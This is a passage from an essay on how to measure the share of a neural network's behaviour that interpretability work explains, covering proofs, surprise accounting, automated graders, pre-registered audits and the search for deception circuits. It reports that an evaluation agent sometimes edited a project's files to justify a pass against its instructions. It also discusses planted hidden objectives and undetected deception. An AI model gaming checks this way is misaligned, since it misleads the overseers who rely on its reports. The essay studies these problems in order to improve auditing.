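The weakness of this standard is that a proof has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues compare such a proof to an ablation that sets everything unexplained to the most damaging values possible. Small errors that cancel out in practice must be counted as if they added up. When the researchers simplified each matrix behind the head's attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in a neural network.

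A proof that guarantees 70% accuracy therefore doesn't show that researchers understand 70% of the mechanism. The missing 30 points come partly from gaps in their understanding and partly from pessimistic assumptions in the proof, which doesn't show how much each contributes. The method also requires a formal definition of a right answer, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but much harder for a chatbot's advice.

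### How much surprise is left

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks that proofs are too strict to be practical for large networks. It wants explanations that assume a network's parts don't interact except in ways someone has pointed out, and that people can revise if they find another interaction. Mathematicians already reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess.

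ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes scoring such explanations in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An explanation is better when the sum of two terms is lower. The first counts the coincidences it relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation.

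ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as the result of a coin toss.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR gate, which is usually TRUE | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
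| Also, the AND and OR gates are swapped, so one half is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete because "A or not A" is always true. The third explanation barely improves on the second, although it is close to the full answer.

This approach handles lookup tables sensibly. If a network has memorised unrelated facts and no shorter account exists, a table of the facts is a good enough explanation. A table of sums would be a poor explanation of a network that can add, because an account of how the network adds should leave less total surprise.

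ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) defines a model as fully understood when the total surprise of an explanation is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. ARC applied this definition to tiny networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 inputs | Fully understood |
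| 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood, though less clearly |
| 432 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

The explanation of the smallest network takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of its parameters, 4 for comparing certain numbers calculated from them, and about 22 for two pairs of numbers that are almost exactly equal. ARC says the total "plausibly" matches the amount of optimisation that produced the network, and that amount is itself an estimate.

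The largest of the three networks shows that an explanation many people would call good can still fall well short of this standard. ARC worked out what several of the network's 16 neurons approximately compute, such as the largest number so far. It then used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, or use what it knew to adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy. GPT-2 small has more than 250,000 times as many parameters as the trained network.

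ARC now concentrates on a target that it generally considers easier, which it discusses in *Competing with sampling*. The target is to estimate a model's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as by running the model on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. ARC says that achieving even this for the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough.

Researchers have made more progress on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm that beats sampling on these networks. It can sometimes estimate an output's probability to within 30%, even when the output is so rare that sampling with the same amount of compute would have about a 1% chance of producing it. But a random network hasn't learned anything, so this result is little evidence that the algorithm could explain a learned skill.

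Researchers cannot currently use proofs or surprise accounting to grade explanations of a commercial language model. To estimate what percentage of such a model's behaviour is understood, they have to rely on human judgement, predictions and interventions.

### Partial credit

Many explanations are partly right, so the percentage also depends on how much credit they get. Suppose a model completes "17 + 28 =" with "45". An attribution graph shows features for addition and for two-digit numbers, and these features raise the probability of every two-digit number. The graph explains why the model answered with a number rather than a word, but not why it answered 45 rather than 46.

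This graph contains nothing about how the model adds, yet a formula could give it a generous score. If the model has 50,000 tokens to choose from and the graph narrows them to about 100, the graph accounts for 9.0 of the 15.6 bits needed to pick out the answer, or 57%.

One remedy is to decide, before looking at the graph, which contrasts an explanation must account for. For this prompt, the contrasts might be why the model gave a number, why the last digit is 5 and why the first is 4. The graph would then score one out of three. A safety team might give the first contrast no weight, because only the choice between answers matters for its purposes.

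Researchers should also publish how many explanations got each grade, because readers can't work this out from an average. Suppose that of 100 explanations, 10 are complete, 40 are partial and 50 fail. The fraction understood is 10% if partial explanations get no credit, 30% if they get half credit and 50% if they get full credit.

### Automated explainers and graders

Researchers have started to test whether AI agents can produce and grade explanations. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents 84 circuits from small transformers that other researchers had built to carry out known programs. Because the programs were known, the correct explanation of each of the circuits' 163 parts was available. The agents only had to explain the circuits, not find them. For each part, an agent made observations,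 proposed a role, and tested it by intervening on the model, with up to three attempts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at labelling the parts, choosing the right label out of five for 79% of them, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at describing what each circuit does overall, and was correct for 83% of the circuits.

The written descriptions of individual parts were weaker. Two language models graded each description 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right or 2 for right, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. With grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best agent averaged 0.59. The share of its descriptions that were fully right could be anywhere from 18%, if all the others were partly right, to 59%, if all the others were wrong.

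The automated grades were fairly close to human ones. On 68 descriptions that people also graded, agreement (κ) was 0.76 between the language models and the people, and 0.83 between the two people. However, all the graders could compare each description with the correct answer. Nobody has correct answers for a random sample of a commercial model's behaviour, so automated graders may do much worse there.

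A grader who sees only the final explanation may also miss that nobody tested it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified the overall task about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the model it was explaining in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading that model. An agent might remember the published answer for a famous circuit, so Khan and colleagues left out indirect object identification.

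They also tried their agent on an ordinary language model, using a ten-part circuit with which Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. People graded the descriptions:

| Model running the agent | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the artificial circuits, but here it often described signals that only correlated with the answer as causes of it. Ten parts are a small sample, but the reversal suggests that an agent's accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to real models.

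MechEvalAgent, described in *The Story is Not the Science*, grades whole research projects. It reruns the code and checks whether the claims match the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced and whether they generalise. For example, it flagged an AI-written study for claiming strong support for a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance.

On 30 projects, MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checks, a figure that is not corrected for agreement by chance. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found (77%) and reported another 51 that they had not. If all 51 are real, the experts missed more than a third of the problems, and if none are, 43% of the agent's reports were false alarms. The experts rated its evaluations highly, which suggests that many of the 51 are real, but these experts also co-wrote the study, and only one of them reviewed each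 project.

The agent also needed supervision. In some early runs, it edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. The researchers add that its yes-or-no checklists are brittle when the evidence is mixed, as it often is for partial explanations.

MechEvalAgent's main advantage is speed. It usually took under half an hour on AI-written projects and about an hour on human-written ones, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project. But a project can pass every check and still explain only a small part of what the model does, so MechEvalAgent's grades don't measure understanding.

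A larger sample wouldn't correct a grader's errors either. Suppose 10% of the explanations in a sample are adequate, and an automated grader passes 90% of the adequate ones and 20% of the rest. It will pass 27% of the sample, and two thirds of those passes will be mistakes. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share passed − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

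Here that gives (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. But if they believed the false-pass rate was 25%, they would get 3%. A percentage based on the agents' verdicts alone could easily depend more on grading errors than on how much of the model anyone understands. To measure the rates well enough, experts would have to grade a random subset of the same explanations, including many that the agent had passed. Agents could already save those experts a lot of time by running the interventions and rejecting explanations that clearly fail.

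## Combining the measures in one audit

Researchers can sample prompts at random without testing their explanations, or test explanations thoroughly on tasks they picked themselves. An audit could do both. Nobody seems to have run a complete one on a language model, but methods exist for each step:

1. Before seeing any results, the auditors write down which model they will study, the sampling frame, the weight of each item and the standard an explanation must meet.
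2. They draw the sample at random and publish the list.
3. They try to explain every item, with the same time limit for each.
4. They test each explanation by intervening on the model, using prompts that played no part in finding it.
5. People who didn't write the explanations grade them. A few deliberately false explanations in the pile show how often the graders pass a bad one.
6. The auditors publish the result for every item, including those they abandoned.

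### Why the rules come first

Outsiders can rarely tell afterwards whether someone picked the most flattering explanation out of several. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, which covers explanations that tell people what would have changed a model's decision about them. In one example, a lender has five valid explanations for rejecting an applicant. The lender's rule is to prefer the explanation with the fewest changes, but that one reveals that her gender mattered. The lender therefore announces a different rule that favours an explanation without gender. Both rules are reasonable, and the applicant can't see that the lender switched after looking at the results.

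Cherry-picking can be hard to detect even for auditors with full access to the procedure, so Hinns and colleagues recommend constraining the procedure instead. Circuit researchers have at least as much freedom as the lender, because they can specify a circuit for a single behaviour in thousands of ways. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical pass marks in advance, so that a claim that misses one has failed in a specific way and nobody can quietly swap it for a weaker claim.

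Some studies of language models already follow parts of this design. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) fixed six predictions and a pass mark for each before computing any result on the held-out data, then reported every outcome. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) sorted its registered predictions into passed, failed and unscoreable, and never recounted an unscoreable one as a pass or a failure.

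An audit needs an extra rule for unscoreable items, because they still belong to the total. If 40 of 200 items pass and 10 are unscoreable, the fraction understood is between 20% and 25%. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) keeps every row in the total, whatever the model answered. Medical researchers do something similar in an intention-to-treat analysis, where patients who stop taking a drug still count in the group they started in. The plan also sets a penalty for departing from it, and after one departure the researchers had to downgrade all the study's claims to "descriptive only".

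### The closest existing work

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full audit in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They studied seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks, including indirect object identification and naming a country's capital. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of attention heads that might carry the answer. To test a set, they ran the model on one prompt while copying in those heads' outputs from another prompt. The test succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer.

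A typical claim was that some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. Before the first live test, He and colleagues registered their claims, the candidate sets, and how many interventions they expected to need to settle each claim. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and 89% of these took a number of interventions within the predicted range.

The 99% success rate does not measure how much of the model's behaviour is understood, because He and colleagues chose the tasks, and they registered the claims only after a pilot had estimated how well the candidate sets worked. The claims also cover only which heads carry the answer, not how the model arrives at it.

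Simulations by He and colleagues show why an audit should test explanations on fresh prompts. Researchers often try many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and check whether the best one clears a threshold, but the best of many candidates usually scores well partly by luck. When the claims were false by half a percentage point, this method accepted 38% of them with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The method He and colleagues propose keeps collecting evidence until it reaches a preset error level, and it accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 trials.

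An audit also has to name a single model. Three models from one family recall capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needs two attention heads to carry the answer, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion need three. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. Strictly speaking, an audit applies only to the instance the auditors studied.

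### An invented audit of 200 tokens

Suppose auditors draw 200 tokens at random from a month of a model's chats. For each token, they check whether the replacement model predicts the same token as the original. If it does, they spend up to two hours trying to read the attribution graph. If they can read it, they write down what they expect to happen when they change the features that seem to matter, then change them.

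As a control, they also change random features, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* does. The random set has the same number of features as the explanation, spread over the layers in the same way. An explanation passes if its features have the predicted effect and the random ones don't.

| Stage | Tokens entering | Tokens passing | Share of those entering | Share of the sample |
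|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement model predicts the same token | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| The auditors can read the graph | 100 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| The explanation survives intervention tests | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20% |

The fraction understood is 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 15% to 26%. The fraction will be lower if outside graders reject some of the 40 explanations.

The ten explanations that fail in the last stage were readable and probably convincing. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a real example. On 300 prompts for indirect object identification, GPT-2 small's accuracy varied by more than 80 percentage points depending on which object one person gave the other. One sparse autoencoder feature differed strongly between the model's successes and failures, so it looked like the cause. But ablating it did not restore accuracy, and the top feature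 changed when the researchers repeated the analysis with different random seeds.

The first stage is strict, because a graph can be useful even when the replacement model predicts a different token. To see how much this rule matters, the auditors could read 20 of the 100 graphs they skipped, chosen at random. If four of those passed the other two stages, about 20 of the 100 would probably pass, and the fraction without the first stage would be about 30%. The official result would still be 20%, because the auditors fixed the rule in advance.

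### When shares can be multiplied

The auditors can multiply 50% by 50% by 80% because each share is out of the tokens that passed the previous stage:

P(all three) = P(match) × P(readable | match) × P(survives | match and readable)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose instead that one team reports that the replacement model matches on 50% of tokens, and another team reports that people can read 25% of the graphs. Neither gives results for individual tokens. If all the readable graphs belong to matching tokens, 25% of tokens meet both conditions. If they all belong to the other tokens, none do. For any two shares a and b of the same total,

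max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share meeting both ≤ min(a, b)

Multiplying the two shares gives 12.5%, but this is right only if the conditions are independent. They probably aren't, because the features are likely to be easier to interpret on tokens where they reproduce the model well, which would put the true share above 12.5%. The range of possible values is narrower when both shares are high. For example, if the shares are 90% and 80%, between 70% and 80% of tokens meet both conditions. If both teams had studied the same tokens and published results for each token, readers could count how many meet both conditions.

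Taking the survival rate for the last stage from another study would also be a mistake. Even if 80% of published explanations survive intervention tests, the audit's own explanations may survive less often, because researchers are more likely to publish the ones that survived. If only 40% of the audit's 50 readable explanations survived, the fraction understood would be 10% instead of 20%.

### A similar estimate for the brain

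Neuroscientists have combined shares in this way to estimate how much they understand of V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini et al., 2005) describes an estimate by Olshausen and Field, who thought that researchers might have missed as much as 60% of V1's neurons because searching with an electrode tends to find the most active cells. For the recorded neurons, models typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying these shares by the remaining 40% of neurons gives 12% to 16%. Olshausen and Field concluded that as much as 85% of V1's function was still unaccounted for.

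This estimate counts the missed neurons as entirely unexplained. If the models predicted them as well as they predicted the recorded neurons, the share explained would be 30% to 40%. The only way to find out whether they did was to record from more of the missed neurons.

The Allen Institute for Brain Science later ran a much broader survey of the mouse visual cortex, using a standard set of stimuli. Much of the earlier work had used stimuli that researchers tuned by hand for each neuron, according to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*. Technology Networks, a science news site, reports that fewer than 10% of the 60,000 neurons followed the textbook model. About a third of the rest didn't respond reliably to anything the researchers showed. One of the study's leaders said the earlier findings described a very small fraction of the cells but were not mistakes.

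Even this survey was not a simple random sample, because the researchers used genetically modified mice in which the microscope could detect only certain kinds of cell. But it shows how much findings can change when researchers stop choosing cases that suit their methods.

Predictions of neurons' responses have also improved. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports small neural networks that explain 71% of the variance in a new set of V1 recordings. A network can predict a neuron's response without showing how the cortex produces it, so this figure doesn't measure how much of V1 neuroscientists understand.

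### Rare cases that an average hides

A random sample of 200 tokens could easily miss the rare cases that matter most to a safety team, so the audit should sample those separately. Statisticians call this stratified sampling and call each group a stratum. Suppose a model takes a million actions a month as an agent, and 1,000 of them change its own permissions.

The auditors might draw 60 of the 1,000 permission changes and 140 of the 999,000 other actions. To estimate the average over all actions, they weight each sampled action by the number it stands for:

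weight = actions in the stratum / actions sampled from it

Each sampled permission change stands for about 17 actions, and each sampled ordinary action for about 7,136. If the auditors explain 56 of the 140 ordinary actions and none of the permission changes, the weighted average is just under 40%. Without the weights, they would get 56 out of 200, or 28%, which reflects how they divided the sample rather than how often the model takes each kind of action.

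The average gives almost no information about the rare stratum. If the auditors had explained 20% of ordinary actions a year earlier, the average would have since doubled, with the permission changes still completely unexplained. If they could explain every permission change, the average would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Each stratum's share also needs its own margin of error. After explaining none of 60 sampled permission changes, the auditors can be fairly confident that they could explain fewer than 5% of all 1,000.

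Stratifying also requires a way to find the rare cases. If a filter catches only 800 of the 1,000 permission changes, the auditors draw their sample of 60 from those 800, which are probably the most obvious ones. The other 200 stay among the ordinary actions, where a sample of 140 has a 97% chance of missing them all. The filter is more likely to miss a stealthy change, so the auditors need to estimate how many cases it misses.

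A model's mistakes make another useful stratum. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces the causes of language models' failures on several benchmarks. It lists the number of failures on each benchmark and the share that were clean enough to analyse. Readers need both figures. If 60% of failures are clean and researchers explain half of the clean ones, they have explained 30% of all failures.

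### What finding nothing is worth

An audit result of 20% suggests that if the same auditors draw another token from the same frame, they have about a one in five chance of explaining it to the same standard. The result doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous mechanism.

Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who report that they "found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computation. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Bayes' rule shows how much such a search should change someone's mind. Let π be the probability of a deception circuit before the search, and let q be the probability that the search would find the circuit if it exists. If the search raises no false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

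π(1 − q) / (1 − πq)

Suppose π is 10%. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and the researchers would certainly recognise it, q equals the share of the computation they examined. The first row of the table uses these assumptions, and the other rows relax them.

| Assumptions | After examining 30% | After examining 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere, always recognised | 7.2% | 1.1% |
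| Equally likely anywhere, recognised half the time | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Nine times as likely in an unexamined part as in an examined part of the same size, always recognised | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Nine times as likely in an unexamined part, recognised half the time | 9.8% | 7.7% |

Examining 90% of the computation makes a deception circuit very unlikely under the first row's assumptions, but barely changes its estimated probability under the last row's.

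Researchers usually examine the parts that their tools handle best, and a mechanism for deceiving people may be complicated or rarely active, so the unexamined parts are probably more likely to contain it. If researchers instead look first at the parts most relevant to deception, they might have a 70% chance of finding the circuit, if it exists, after examining only 30% of the computation, and finding nothing would lower the probability that it exists to about 3%. But Barez and colleagues warn that a team could check the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and miss others that contribute to deception despite their harmless descriptions.

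A circuit may also be spread over several places. Suppose it has five parts, each equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, independently of the others. Researchers who examine 30% of the computation have an 83% chance of seeing at least one part, but only a 0.2% chance of seeing all five. Finding nothing lowers the probability that the circuit exists from 10% to about 2% if one part is enough to detect it, but leaves it at about 10% if all five are needed.

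Researchers may fail to recognise the full mechanism even in tiny networks they have studied closely. Barez and colleagues recount that one team explained how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third then showed that both were incomplete.

Auditors could estimate their chance of recognising a mechanism by planting some in copies of the model and seeing how many they find. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) trained three hidden objectives into a Mistral model, one of them about the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Two standard methods ranked the relevant features 12th and 9th on average, so someone who read the top 20 would usually have seen them. But the paper tested the methods with prompts matched to each objective, which auditors looking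 for an unknown objective wouldn't have. A feature about the Flying Spaghetti Monster is also easier to recognise than one for deception.

The table can't be applied to the invented audit by setting the examined share to 20%, because that figure is a share of tokens. The audit's chance of covering the mechanism depends on how often the mechanism is active. If it acts on one token in 100, and those tokens are as easy to explain as any others, there is a 33% chance that it acts on at least one of the 40 explained tokens. If it acts on one token in 10,000, the chance is 0.4%.

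Showing that something exists is usually much easier than showing that it doesn't. He et al. needed only 120 to 200 live tests to certify that a model has a single direction whose removal stops it from refusing most harmful requests. They needed 100,000 to 300,000 to certify that no pair of attention heads in a model was enough to carry the answer on one task. A deception circuit could involve far more than two heads, and nobody has a list of the prompts that would activate it. Barez et al. therefore recommend that researchers state exactly where they looked, for example by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores.
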